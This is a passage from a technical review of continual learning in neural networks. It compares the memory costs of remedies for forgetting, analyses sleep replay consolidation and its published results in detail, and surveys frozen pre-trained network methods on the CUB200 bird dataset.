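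FearNet is weak on new species partly because it sometimes chooses the wrong memory. When Kemker and Kanan indicated which memory held each species, $\Omega_{new}$ rose from 0.598 to 0.729, while the other two scores rose by less than 0.05. With less frequent sleep phases, FearNet retained the original species better but recalled new ones less well.

These scores don't show how FearNet would do on two halves of 100 species, because its protocol has a hundred changes of task instead of one. The joint networks also score differently, about 60% here and 82% in Tadros and colleagues' experiment.

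### What each remedy costs

The table gives estimates of the extra memory each method needs on the digit pairs while the network trains on 8 and 9. The estimates are for van de Ven and Tolias's network of 478,410 weights, assuming four bytes per weight and one byte per pixel.

| Method | What it keeps | Old images stored | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | A saved value and an importance per weight, for each old task | None | 15.3 |
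| Online EWC | One saved value and one importance per weight | None | 3.8 |
| SI | The same, plus a running total per weight | None | 5.7 |
| OWM | One projector per layer | None | 3.7 |
| LwF | A copy of the network | None | 1.9 |
| Generative replay | A generator, and copies of the generator and classifier | None | 10.5 |
| Replay of 0.75% of old data | Images and labels | About 360 | 0.3 |
| iCaRL | Images and a copy of the network | Up to 2,000 | 3.5 |

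Saving memory is not a good reason to avoid replay on MNIST, because all 60,000 training images take up only 47 MB and some weight-protection methods need more. Orthogonal gradient descent, a relative of OWM, saves gradients from old tasks and removes their directions from later updates. Singh and colleagues calculate that it needs 1,442 MB on the digit pairs, about 30 times the size of the training set. Their own method, which keeps only some of the gradients, needs 154 MB.

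The bird features are larger, at about 8 kB per photograph, but there are only 5,994 training photographs, so all their features take up 49 MB. Keeping the features of every photograph from the first half would take 25 MB. For Tadros and colleagues' network, EWC would need about 7 MB and OWM's projectors about 18 MB.

Kemker and Kanan present FearNet as memory-efficient. On CIFAR-100 it needed 10.7 MB, compared with 17.6 MB for iCaRL and 4.1 GB for methods that store all the training data. Most of FearNet's memory was used to store covariance matrices. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix cut the total to 3.8 MB but lowered $\Omega_{all}$ from 0.959 to 0.800.

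FearNet's memory saving disappears on CUB200. Its compressed layer for this dataset has 300 units, so it stores a matrix of 90,000 numbers for each species, or about 72 MB for all 200. Storing the features of the entire training set would take less space, because CUB200 has only 30 training photographs per species, while CIFAR-100 has 500 per class.

The better reason to avoid stored examples is that the old data may not be available. *Layers Matter* points out that privacy or data-retention rules can forbid keeping it. EWC, SI, LwF and generative replay keep no images, although a generator that closely reproduces its training images could raise the same privacy concern. Hardware can be an obstacle too. Cook and colleagues note that on the analogue chips they consider, stored images would need either external digital memory or a large area of the chip, and a separate generator would add its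 own weights and training.

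## Can a forgotten task be recovered without its data?

Sleep replay consolidation (SRC) acts after a network has trained on a new task and forgotten the old one, and it uses neither labels nor stored images. Weight protection and replay, by contrast, act during training on the new task. In a run that Tadros and colleagues published in 2020, accuracy on the first digit pair fell to 0% when the network trained on the second pair, and a sleep phase then raised it to 94%. The sleep phase contained no digits, so some of what the network had learned about the first pair must still have been in its weights.

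SRC is therefore both a remedy for forgetting and a test of whether training on a new task erases the old one from the weights or only masks it by giving the newer classes higher logits.

### The sleep phase step by step

During sleep, neurons in the brain fire without input from outside, often in patterns that resemble earlier waking activity, and many neuroscientists think that this helps to stabilise memories. Tadros and colleagues imitate this after each round of ordinary training:

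1. Replace the ReLU rule in every unit with a threshold. The unit now outputs 1 if its input exceeds the threshold, in which case it "fires", and 0 otherwise.
2. Multiply each layer's weights by a scaling factor based on the layer's largest activity during training, so that enough units fire.
3. Feed the network a random pattern of on and off inputs. Each pixel's chance of being on depends on its average brightness over all past training images, so a pixel in the middle comes on more often than one in a corner.
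4. Pass the pattern through the layers and record which units fire.
5. Strengthen a weight if the units at both ends fired. Weaken it if only the receiving unit fired. Leave it alone if the receiving unit stayed silent.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, typically a few hundred times.
7. Remove the scaling factors and put ReLU back.

The method keeps only the average input from old tasks, which is 784 numbers for the digits and 2,048 for the birds, however many tasks there are. Old tasks still recover partially if the input pattern does not depend on past brightness.

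In the full algorithm, a unit adds up its input over several steps. If $v_i$ is the running total of unit $i$, and $s_j$ is 1 when unit $j$ in the layer below fires, then at each step

$$v_i \leftarrow \lambda v_i+\alpha\sum_j w_{ij}s_j$$

The unit fires if $v_i$ exceeds its layer's threshold $\beta$, and the total then returns to zero. Here $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and $\lambda$ is the share of the total that carries over to the next step. The weights change according to

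$$\Delta w_{ij}=\begin{cases}+a & \text{if } s_i=1 \text{ and } s_j=1\\ -b & \text{if } s_i=1 \text{ and } s_j=0\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i=0\end{cases}$$

This rule weakens most weights. Suppose that unit $j$ is on in a share $q$ of the steps in which unit $i$ fires. The weight between them rises on average only if $qa>(1-q)b$, which means

$$q>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

For MNIST, Bazhenov, Dewasurendra and colleagues (2024) used $a=0.000749$ and $b=0.000187$ in *Unsupervised Replay Strategies for Continual Learning with Limited Data*, which puts the break-even point at 0.2. With their input settings, even a pixel that was white in every training image would be on in only about 21% of steps. The weight from almost any pixel to a hidden unit therefore falls, unless the pixel is on unusually often when the unit fires, as it will be if it helps make the unit fire. In their measurements, a small number of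 weights rose and a much larger number fell, which fits this explanation. A weight that was already negative becomes more negative when it falls, so it suppresses its unit more strongly.

In the 2019 version of the method, Krishnan and colleagues made the size of each weight change depend on the weight's current value. They also tested whether sleep helped with noisy or blurred images. In one deliberately undertrained MNIST network, sleep raised accuracy on such images from about 20% to 50%. The 2020 abstract had already switched to weight changes of a fixed size, and the 2022 paper added more datasets and the comparison with other remedies.

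### One update on a tiny network

The network with three hidden units and two classes from the section on why forgetting happens can show what a single update does. It learned an old image with hidden activity (1, 1, 0), then misclassified that image after five training steps on a new one with activity (0, 1, 1). After those steps, the weights into the old class's output unit are (1, −0.05, −1.05) and those into the new class's are (0, 1.05, 1.05).

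Set the threshold to 1, the scaling factor to 1 and both step sizes to 0.1, and suppose the random pattern switches on only the third unit. The old class's unit receives −1.05 and stays silent. The new class's unit receives 1.05 and fires, so only its weights change:

| Hidden unit | State in the random pattern | Weight to the new class, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active only for the old image) | Off | 0 | −0.10 |
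| 2 (active for both images) | Off | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 (active only for the new image) | On | 1.05 | 1.15 |

On the old image, the new logit falls from 1.05 to 0.85 while the old logit stays at 0.95, so the network classifies the image correctly again. On the new image, the new logit is still 2.10, so that answer remains correct.

The update used no label and neither of the two images. It worked because the old class's output weights still favoured the old image, though too weakly to beat the new class. A different random pattern could have done harm. With units 1 and 2 on, the new class's logit on the old image would have risen to 1.25. The threshold also matters. With a threshold of 2, the new class's unit would fire only if units 2 and 3 were both on, and no such pattern lowers the new class's logit on the old image.

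### Results on the two splits

The table gives the final accuracies, in percent, that Tadros and colleagues reported in 2022 for every dataset except CUB200. Replay again uses 0.75% of the old data, and the CIFAR-10 networks trained on pre-trained features.

| Benchmark | Sequential | SRC | OWM | Replay | Replay and SRC | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | 19.49 | 48.47 | 77.04 | 79.91 | 86.47 | 98.02 |
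| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 19.67 | 41.68 | 58.35 | 55.19 | 67.82 | 87.86 |
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 19.01 | 44.55 | 34.23 | 39.39 | 58.24 | 72.43 |
| MNIST, then Fashion-MNIST | 47.18 | 61.33 | 91.29 | 83.13 | 83.18 | 90.05 |

On the MNIST digit pairs, SRC more than doubles the score from sequential training but still scores almost 30 points below OWM. Neither method stores images. On CIFAR-10, SRC scores higher than both OWM and replay. Adding SRC to replay improves the score on all three sets of pairs. On CUB200, it raises the score on the first half of the classes by 14 points but lowers it on the second half by 13.

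The drawback of sleep is clearest on the CUB200 halves. Compared with sequential training, SRC raises accuracy on the first hundred species from 5.32% to 63.2% but lowers it on the second hundred from 95.41% to 45.4%. In 2019, Krishnan and colleagues reported only a minimal loss on the second half, so the balance between the halves probably depends heavily on the settings.

The 2020 abstract gives accuracies for a whole run on the digits, after every training phase and every sleep phase. All numbers are percentages.

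| Pair | Train 1 | Sleep 1 | Train 2 | Sleep 2 | Train 3 | Sleep 3 | Train 4 | Sleep 4 | Train 5 | Sleep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | 93 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Second | 0 | 9 | 99 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 78 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 95 | 71 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 61 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 88 | 0 | 77 |
| Fifth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96 | 69 |
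| All ten digits | 18 | 20 | 20 | 33 | 19 | 45 | 21 | 62 | 19 | 69 |

Each training phase wiped out accuracy on every earlier pair, and each sleep phase restored much of it. Each sleep phase also lowered accuracy on the newest pair by 5 to 27 points.

The digits have unequal numbers of test images, and this run's overall scores fit those numbers only if the first pair was 4/5 and the fourth was 0/1. That matches the order of the best run from 2019, so this run's final score of 69% is well above the average over task orders.

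#### Sleep combined with iCaRL

Tadros and colleagues also ran SRC together with iCaRL. On the digit pairs, the gain depended on the number of stored images:

| Stored images | iCaRL (%) | iCaRL and SRC (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.4 | 70.0 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 65.5 | 78.1 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 92.9 | 92.7 | −0.1 |

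Sleep (SRC) helps when few images are stored but adds nothing when there are 2,000. It also shortens training. With 50 stored images, iCaRL with SRC needed one epoch per task to match iCaRL alone after ten. Averaged over all memory sizes, SRC saved 3.7 of the ten epochs on the digits.

### What sleep changes inside the network

Patches, the toy network with no hidden layer, recovered in the same way as the tiny network above. With 14 shared pixels, it forgot the first pair after training on the second, and got all four images right after SRC. The output units for the old images never fired during sleep, so their weights didn't change. Instead, the weights from pixels unique to the old images to the new output units became negative. An old image then suppressed the new outputs, leaving its own output the highest. Sleep recovered the first pair in this way when the images shared about 12 to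 16 pixels.

For a network with hidden layers, Tadros and colleagues used only the first two digit pairs. The second sleep phase took the network from labelling every image 2 or 3 to getting 90% of the four digits right. They then compared the activity of the hidden layers before and after that sleep:

- Before sleep, the hidden activity for images of different digits was almost as strongly correlated as the activity for images of the same digit. The exception was the pair 2 and 3 in the second hidden layer, which the network had just learned to separate.
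- After sleep, correlations between different digits were close to zero, while those within a digit remained strong. Each image strongly activated fewer units.
- In the first hidden layer, input to the 100 units most responsive to the old pair fell, but input to the corresponding units for the new pair fell more. In the second hidden layer, input to the old pair's units rose and input to the new pair's units fell.

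Lower correlation means less of the overlap that causes forgetting, but Tadros and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain the recovery by itself. If the old pair's units stayed weaker than the new pair's, the network would still choose 2 or 3.

Another experiment tested whether anything like replay happened during sleep. The network received completely random input, to rule out any hint from the average image. The units most responsive to each digit still fired more often than randomly chosen units. But the units for 2 and 3 fired more than those for 0 and 1, so sleep mostly reactivated the newest task. This heavier firing may explain why the newest pair lost the most input in the first layer, since the rule changes only weights into units that fire and mostly weakens them.

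### Is the old task erased or masked?

Tadros and colleagues conclude that information about old tasks remains in the weights even when accuracy has collapsed. The best evidence is that accuracy recovers after a sleep phase that provides no information about which output unit stands for which digit. The link between a 0 and its output unit must therefore have survived training on the later digits.

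The 2020 run provides a rough control. By the second sleep phase, the network had forgotten the first pair and had never trained on the last three, and its accuracy on all four was 0%. After sleep, accuracy was 94% on the first pair and 1%, 3% and 0% on the untrained pairs. The difference can only come from the earlier training on the first pair.

Tadros and colleagues also compared weights directly. After training Patches on both pairs of images, they measured the cosine similarity between the network's weights and those of a network trained on the first pair alone. For two lists of weights $u$ and $w$, this is

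$$\cos(u,w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{|u|\,|w|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was still positive after the network had forgotten the first digit pair.

This is weaker evidence because a positive value is almost guaranteed in a network with no hidden layer. Training on the second pair can't change the weights from pixels that are off in that pair's images. In the tiny network, the weights after learning the old image were (1, 1, 0) for the old class and (0, 0, 0) for the new one. After the network forgot the image, the weights were (1, −0.05, −1.05) and (0, 1.05, 1.05). The cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.32, although the network gets the old image wrong. A positive similarity shows that a trace remains, but not that the network could use it.

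Sometimes a network retains nothing of the forgotten task to recover. Krishnan and colleagues examined hidden units in small networks trained on one pattern and then another. In most cases, sleep left no unit that responded to both patterns, which removed the source of the confusion. In the remaining cases, the units specific to one pattern had output weights close to zero before sleep, and the shared units did all the classifying. Training on the second pattern had overwritten the shared units' weights, so there was no hidden information for sleep to retrieve.

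In the digit experiments, training on new pairs seems to mask much of what the network learned about the old ones and damage some of the rest. In the 2020 run, accuracy on the first pair recovered to 94%, then to only 72%, 65% and 60% after later sleep phases. The decline could reflect lasting damage, but the network also had to choose among more digits each time.

### Recalling the old or weakening the new

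Even if the old task survived in the network, sleep may have recovered it merely by lowering the newest classes' logits until the old classes could score higher. Tadros and colleagues acknowledge that their method both strengthens connections for old tasks and weakens those for the latest one.

Several results suggest that weakening the newest task accounts for a large share of the recovery. In Patches it explains the whole recovery. On CUB200, the gain on the older half comes with a nearly equal loss on the newer half, which is what handicapping the newest species would produce. Sleep also helps networks that have forgotten nothing. In 2024, Bazhenov and colleagues trained a network on 3% of MNIST, with all ten digits mixed together. It scored 32%, and most of its wrong answers were 0, 8 or 9. After sleep it scored 60%, with large gains on 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. There was no old task to recall,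 so sleep must have evened out a bias towards a few classes.

The same experiments are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which sleep only weakens the weights into the newest output units. The output layer stayed silent throughout sleep, so its weights never changed and the whole gain came from the hidden layers. Sleep also added 12.6 points to iCaRL with 100 stored images, even though iCaRL classifies by average hidden activity and ignores the output weights.

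A direct test would give the unslept network a handicap and nothing else:

1. Train on the first half of the birds and then the second, without the final sleep phase.
2. Subtract a constant $c$ from the logits of the second hundred species at test time. Try many values of $c$ and record the accuracy on both halves for each.
3. Run SRC on a copy of the same network and compare its two accuracies with the curve from step 2.

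With $c=0$, accuracy is the same as the sequential network's, about 5% on the first half and 95% on the second. As $c$ grows, accuracy rises on the first half and falls on the second, which traces a curve. If the SRC result of 63.2% and 45.4% lies on this curve, sleep did no more than a single subtraction would. If it lies above the curve, sleep improved the network's knowledge of at least one half. In the tiny network, any $c$ between 0.1 and 3.2 classifies both images correctly, so a subtraction does everything that the sleep update did.

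Two additions would strengthen the test. One is to measure accuracy on the first half before and after sleep, with the second hundred species ruled out as answers. Weakening the newest classes can't change that accuracy much, so a clear rise would be evidence of recall. The other is to run the same sleep phase on a network trained only on the second half, to see how much of the apparent recovery occurs without any memory of the first. The remedies in the main comparison by Tadros and colleagues don't weaken the newest classes in this way.

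### Tuning with the old data

The claim that SRC works without old data doesn't hold for the choice of its thresholds, scaling factors and step sizes. In the 2022 experiments, a genetic algorithm chose these separately for each dataset and network. It started with many random candidate settings, kept those that performed best on the training set, mixed and slightly altered them, and repeated. This score can reward the recovery of old tasks only if it is computed on labelled images from them, which a system that has discarded its old data doesn't have.

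This tuning doesn't undermine the argument that old knowledge survived. The 2019 digit network had nine such settings (three thresholds, three scaling factors, two step sizes and an input rate), and nine numbers can't describe what ten digits look like. They can only affect how well the network recovers the surviving knowledge. But tuning makes the published scores overstate performance in real use, and the handicap test is fair only if $c$ is tuned on the same images.

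Krishnan and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for their summary results on MNIST, but the search has remained standard. *Slumbering to Precision* (2026) uses SRC to make a network's confidence match its accuracy, and again searches for each model's best settings, this time using validation accuracy.

### One sleep phase after several tasks

In the experiments so far, the network usually slept after every task. People don't need to sleep after each new thing they learn, and a single sleep phase at the end would be more practical. In the 2019 paper, one final phase was enough to recover both pairs on Patches. Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan (2026) tested this approach on standard datasets in *Not Just After One*. They trained networks on two, three, four or five tasks in a row, with sleep only after the last one, and repeated each experiment ten times. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they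 used two hidden layers of 1,200 units, as in the 2022 paper. For CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

Each new task caused almost complete forgetting of the earlier ones, but a single sleep phase recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy after sleep declined gradually on MNIST as the number of tasks grew. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply from two tasks to three and then stayed fairly level. The order of the tasks affected how well each one recovered but not the average accuracy.

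Some of the earliest tasks recovered as well as later ones or better, whereas they would have recovered worst if every new task erased a little more. Bazhenov and colleagues infer that the damage depends on how much a task interferes with the others, not on how long ago the network learned it. The gradual fall in the average is harder to interpret, because a network trained on two pairs chooses among four digits and one trained on five pairs chooses among ten. A jointly trained network loses little accuracy from the extra digits, but a partly restored one may lose more.

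### Sleep in networks that settle

*Toward Lifelong Learning in Equilibrium Propagation* (Kubo, Delanois and Bazhenov, 2025) applies SRC to recurrent networks, whose layers also send signals back. Equilibrium propagation trains such a network by letting it settle into a stable state, nudging its output slightly towards the right answer so that it settles into a second, and changing the weights according to the difference between the two. Each weight's update needs only information from the units it connects, which makes the method more plausible as a model of the brain than ordinary gradient descent.

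The digit network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and trained for three epochs per pair. The researchers averaged over different task orders and compared it with an identical network that they trained by ordinary gradient methods:

| Training on the digit pairs | Equilibrium propagation (%) | Ordinary gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 24.76 | 20.88 |
| SRC | 64.68 | 65.41 |
| Replay of 2% of old data | 31.15 | 29.57 |
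| Replay and SRC | 67.77 | 66.92 |
| Joint | 96.59 | 96.36 |

Sleep worked equally well with both training methods. A recurrent network without connections from the output back to the hidden layer reached only 49.88% with SRC, close to the 48.47% of the 2022 feedforward network, so the feedback connections may be responsible for the improvement. As in the earlier work, most weights fell during sleep and the hidden activity for different digits became less alike. The five sleep phases added about three minutes to a four-minute training run.

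Two of the comparisons make SRC look better than it should, the first being the one with replay. Kubo and colleagues found, in a single task order, that replay needed at least 15% of the old data to match SRC alone. But in the 2022 experiments, replaying only 0.75% of the old data scored 79.91%, well above any of the SRC scores here. In that version, old images accounted for 80% of the loss by the last pair, and training ran for ten epochs. When 2% of the old data is simply mixed in, old images make up only about 7% of the last round of training, so the replay here was probably far weaker than it could have been.

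The second comparison is with OWM. The paper describes its recurrent network as comparable or better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but its own table shows OWM scoring higher on both, with 77.04% against 64.68% on MNIST and 58.35% against 45.73% on Fashion-MNIST. SRC is far ahead on CIFAR-10, at 81.30% against 34.23%, but the two networks used different pre-trained features for that dataset, and those in the recurrent experiment came from a network that had already trained on CIFAR-10.

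The settings again came from a genetic search, which scored each candidate by its average accuracy over all tasks on a held-out tenth of the training data. Each score therefore depended on labelled images of the old digits. The SRC studies from 2019 to 2026 described above come largely from the same researchers, so an independent replication would add more than another variant.

### Replay without a sleep phase

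A network has to stop working during sleep, and between sleep phases it still can't recognise the old classes. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose replaying old memories during normal operation instead. Their method stores up to 1,000 images, so it doesn't recover a task without data, but it is relevant to the question of where the old knowledge is lost.

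The network has hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. In each layer, only the most active 10% of units respond to an image, and the rest stay silent. With every batch of 16 new images, the network also trains on 16 stored ones, but the stored images can change a hidden weight only if the unit at one end of it is silent for the new batch. Replay therefore barely changes the hidden layers' response to the new images. Units that have just fired stay silent for the next batch, so replay can change more weights.

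Zhang and colleagues compared this with an offline "night", which pauses after each epoch to replay 20 batches of 256 stored images. These are the scores on the class-incremental digit pairs:

| Method | Five epochs per pair (%) | One epoch per pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Replay that changes only the output layer | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| Offline night, same network | 89.0 | 76.9 |
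| Offline night, best network size | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Replay during operation | 91.6 | 91.8 |

The final scores with five epochs are close, and on a second held-out set of images the same-network night trailed continuous replay by only 0.3 points. The methods differ more during training. After a change of task, accuracy on the old pairs dropped by an average of 38 points with the night and 1.5 points with continuous replay. Continuous replay needed more computation, training for 8.8 minutes against 1.4 for the night and replaying about twice as many images.

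Resting the units that have just fired matters more than protecting the current response. The network still scored 91.5% with resting but no restriction on which weights replay may change. DER++, which replays old images with their old logits, reached 93.1% with five epochs under the same schedule and 90.2% with one.

The "night" here replays real images, whereas SRC uses noise, so these scores don't show how SRC would compare. The second row of the table is more relevant to whether forgetting is only masking. If training on new digits had only raised their logits, replay restricted to the output layer should have restored most of the old correct answers. It closed less than a third of the gap between no replay and the full method, and its score varied by about 11 points between runs. The same restriction lowered accuracy on shuffled MNIST from 94.1% to 81.2%, so it accounts for part of the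 shortfall. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the hidden layers in this network had changed too much for adjusting the output layer alone to be enough.

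## Keeping a pre-trained network frozen

New training can overwrite old knowledge only if it changes the weights. Much recent work on CUB200 therefore takes a large network pre-trained on other photographs, keeps its weights frozen, and stores one average feature vector per species. The system then labels each new photograph with the species whose average is nearest to the photograph's features. In the bird experiment by Tadros and colleagues, all the forgetting happened in the small classifier on top of the frozen features. Classifying by the nearest average replaces that classifier with one that needs no training.

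### Three species and two features

If $f(x)$ is the list of features for photograph $x$, and species $y$ has $n_y$ training photographs, its average is

$$\bar c_y=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{x\in y} f(x)$$

Zhou, Cai and colleagues call this method SimpleCIL in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023). They compare a new photograph with each average by cosine similarity, so only the direction of the feature vector matters. The invented example below uses ordinary distance, which gives the same answers here. Each species has two training photographs with two features each. The new photograph shows an albatross and has features (4, 2.5).

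| Species | Training photographs | Average | Distance from the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross | (4, 1) and (6, 1) | (5, 1) | 1.80 |
| Wren | (1, 4) and (1, 6) | (1, 5) | 3.91 |
| Gull, added later | (3, 3) and (5, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.50 |

When the system has learned only albatrosses and wrens, it labels the photograph correctly. After it also learns gulls, it labels the same photograph "gull" because the gull average is nearer. The albatross and wren averages have not changed, so the system has lost nothing it learned earlier.

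Learning the gulls first would have produced the same three averages and the same mistake, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the photographs or on how they are grouped into tasks. Training in sequence therefore gives exactly the same classifier as computing all the averages at once, and any fall in accuracy comes from having more classes to choose from. When Zhou and colleagues added ten species of CUB200 at a time, SimpleCIL's accuracy averaged 92.20% over the 20 steps but was 86.73% after the last one. The forgetting measure would still be above zero for such a system, because it counts any drop in accuracy on an old task, whatever the cause.

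iCaRL also classifies by class averages, but its network keeps training, so it has to recompute them from stored images. With a frozen network, 200 averages of 768 features take up only 0.6 MB. One average may represent a species badly if its photographs fall into distinct groups, such as birds in flight and birds on a branch. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *Cognitively-Inspired Model for Incremental Learning Using a Few Examples*, allow for this by starting an additional average whenever a photograph lies too far from the existing ones for its species.

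### Prompts and adapters

Most of these methods use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between the tokens over many layers. An extra token collects information about the whole image, and its final values serve as the features. The usual choice, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million weights and produces 768 features per image. It is typically pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million photographs.

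Features from a frozen network may not suit the new images, so many methods train a small addition to it. In L2P (for "learning to prompt"), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, introduced, the additions are prompts, extra tokens that join the image's own. L2P works in three steps:

1. The frozen network computes the features of the image.
2. L2P compares these with a learned key attached to each prompt in a shared pool, and picks the prompts whose keys match best.
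3. The network processes the image again with those prompts added, and an output layer classifies the result.

The prompts, their keys and the output layer are still trained, so forgetting can occur in any of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute L2P's loss of accuracy to later tasks overwriting the prompts and to uneven weights in the output layer. Picking the wrong prompts causes further errors. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives the example of a Persian cat whose features match the key for tabby cats. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) replaces the selection with a weighted mixture of prompt components, so the classification loss can also train the weighting.

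An adapter is a small side branch inside each layer of the transformer. It squeezes the 768 numbers in a token down to a few, applies ReLU, expands them again and adds the result to the layer's normal output:

$$\text{output}=\text{MLP}(x)+\text{ReLU}(x\,W_{down})\,W_{up}$$

Here MLP is the layer's own frozen computation. With 16 numbers in the middle, the adapters for all 12 layers have about 295,000 weights, or 0.3% of the network. APER, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains the adapters on the first task only, then freezes everything and computes class averages from the original and adapted features together.

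The table shows final accuracy on CUB200 in their experiments. Every method started from the same ViT-B/16 and learned ten species at a time.

| Method | What trains | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All weights | 13.96 |
| Adapter, trained on every task | One adapter and the output layer | 52.99 |
| L2P | Prompts, keys and the output layer | 56.25 |
| CODA-Prompt | Prompt components and the output layer | 73.37 |
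| SimpleCIL | Nothing | 86.73 |
| APER with an adapter | One adapter, on the first ten species | 86.73 |

A frozen pre-trained network with no further training beat L2P by 30 points. The adapter in APER made no difference on CUB200, but it raised accuracy from 54.55% to 64.33% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

*Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes EASE, which trains a separate adapter for each task, then freezes it. EASE joins the features from all the adapters into one long list. Each new adapter also needs class averages for the old species, whose photographs are no longer available. EASE estimates these averages by measuring how similar each old species is to each new one in the old features, then weighting the new species' averages by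 those similarities. This works well only if similar species stay similar under the new adapter.

### Random projections before the averages

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, improve the classifier without training it by gradient descent. Their method first multiplies the 768 features by a fixed table of random numbers to get 10,000 new ones, and applies ReLU to the result. Call this longer list $h$. It then keeps two sums over all the training photographs, and uses them to score each species for a new photograph:

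$$G=\sum_x h_x h_x^{\top},\qquad c_y=\sum_{x\in y}h_x,\qquad s_y=h^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}c_y$$

The matrix $G$ records which features tend to be active together, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Averages for different classes tend to be similar because many features are active for most images, and the inverse of $G$ removes much of what they share.

In the three-species example, with the two raw features and no $\lambda$, the albatross photograph scores 0.42 for albatross, 0.38 for gull and 0.18 for wren, so the matrix has corrected the mistake. However, it now misclassifies both of the gull's training photographs. This happens because the gull's average lies between the other two, and a weighted sum of only two features leaves a very narrow range in which gull scores highest. The random projection is meant to ease this problem by providing many more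 features to separate the classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 71.6% with 100 random features to 88.8% with 10,000. On ImageNet-R, the projection gave no benefit without a nonlinear function such as ReLU after it.

Both $G$ and $c_y$ are sums, so the order of the classes can't affect them either. McDonnell and colleagues tried three random class orders and got the same or nearly the same final accuracy each time. The complete method, which also trains an adapter on the first task, scored 90.3% on CUB200 learned in ten steps of 20 species. Fine-tuning the whole network on all 200 species at once gave 90.5%, and plain class averages gave 85.1%.

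The method's weak point is storage. At four bytes per number, $G$ takes 400 MB during training, while the original features of all 9,430 training photographs in this experiment would take 29 MB. On a dataset as small as CUB200, the method saves no memory over keeping the features, though it does avoid keeping individual examples.

Several recent methods build on RanPAC. *AnaCP* (2025) adds a second projection, also calculated directly, that adapts the features to the classes. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) points out that too many random features can make the step-by-step updates numerically unstable. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) keeps only each image's strongest projected features and looks for ways to store the sums within a memory budget.

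### CUB200 scores in 2026

The most common protocol in 2026 adds 20 species at a time in ten steps. Zhao, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning*, reran ten earlier methods this way, all starting from a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Some of their results:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Average over the ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
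| Full fine-tuning | 55.29 | 70.30 |
| L2P | 71.98 | 81.80 |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.45 | 84.65 |
| SimpleCIL | 82.28 | 91.85 |
| EASE | 84.18 | 90.20 |
| APER | 86.82 | 91.84 |
| DLEPEM, their own method | 87.70 | 92.31 |

DLEPEM trains a small set of low-rank additions for each task and then freezes it. For a new photograph, it uses stored averages to identify the task, switches on that task's additions, and chooses among the task's 20 species. When the researchers gave it the correct task, its average accuracy rose from 92.31% to 97.15%, so about five points of its error come from choosing the wrong task.

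In Zhao and colleagues' CUB200 results, DLEPEM leads SimpleCIL and APER by about half a point. They report a lead of 2.11 points over the strongest earlier method, but that figure compares DLEPEM with EASE, which has a lower average than both SimpleCIL and APER in the same table.

The final score for SimpleCIL also looks wrong. Its standard deviation over three runs is 6.35 points, but the average over the ten steps, which includes the final score, has a standard deviation of 0.00. SimpleCIL only takes averages, so it has almost no randomness. The 86.73% from the 2023 experiments is more plausible, because the number of steps doesn't affect this method. DLEPEM would then be about one point better than training nothing.

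Scores vary much more for methods that keep training. Full fine-tuning ended at 55.29% here and at 13.96% in the 2023 experiments. Having half as many steps here probably doesn't explain the 41-point gap, so the training settings must have differed too. The number of steps clearly matters for L2P, which scored 69.7% with five steps, 65.2% with ten and 56.3% with twenty.

Few of these papers give a number for forgetting on CUB200. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracies, and McDonnell and colleagues show forgetting as curves. The gap between the average and final scores is a poor substitute for a forgetting measure because it also includes the effect of adding species.

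*LDEPrompt* (2026) and *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) use the same steps of 20 classes and the same kind of pre-trained network. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) starts from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions, and *CI-CBM* (2026) starts from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. A ranking of these methods by accuracy would largely reflect differences between their pre-trained networks.

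### Five photographs per species

The few-shot version of the experiment tests whether a system can learn new species from very little data. The system first learns 100 species from all their training photographs, then learns another 100 in ten steps of ten species each, with five photographs per species.

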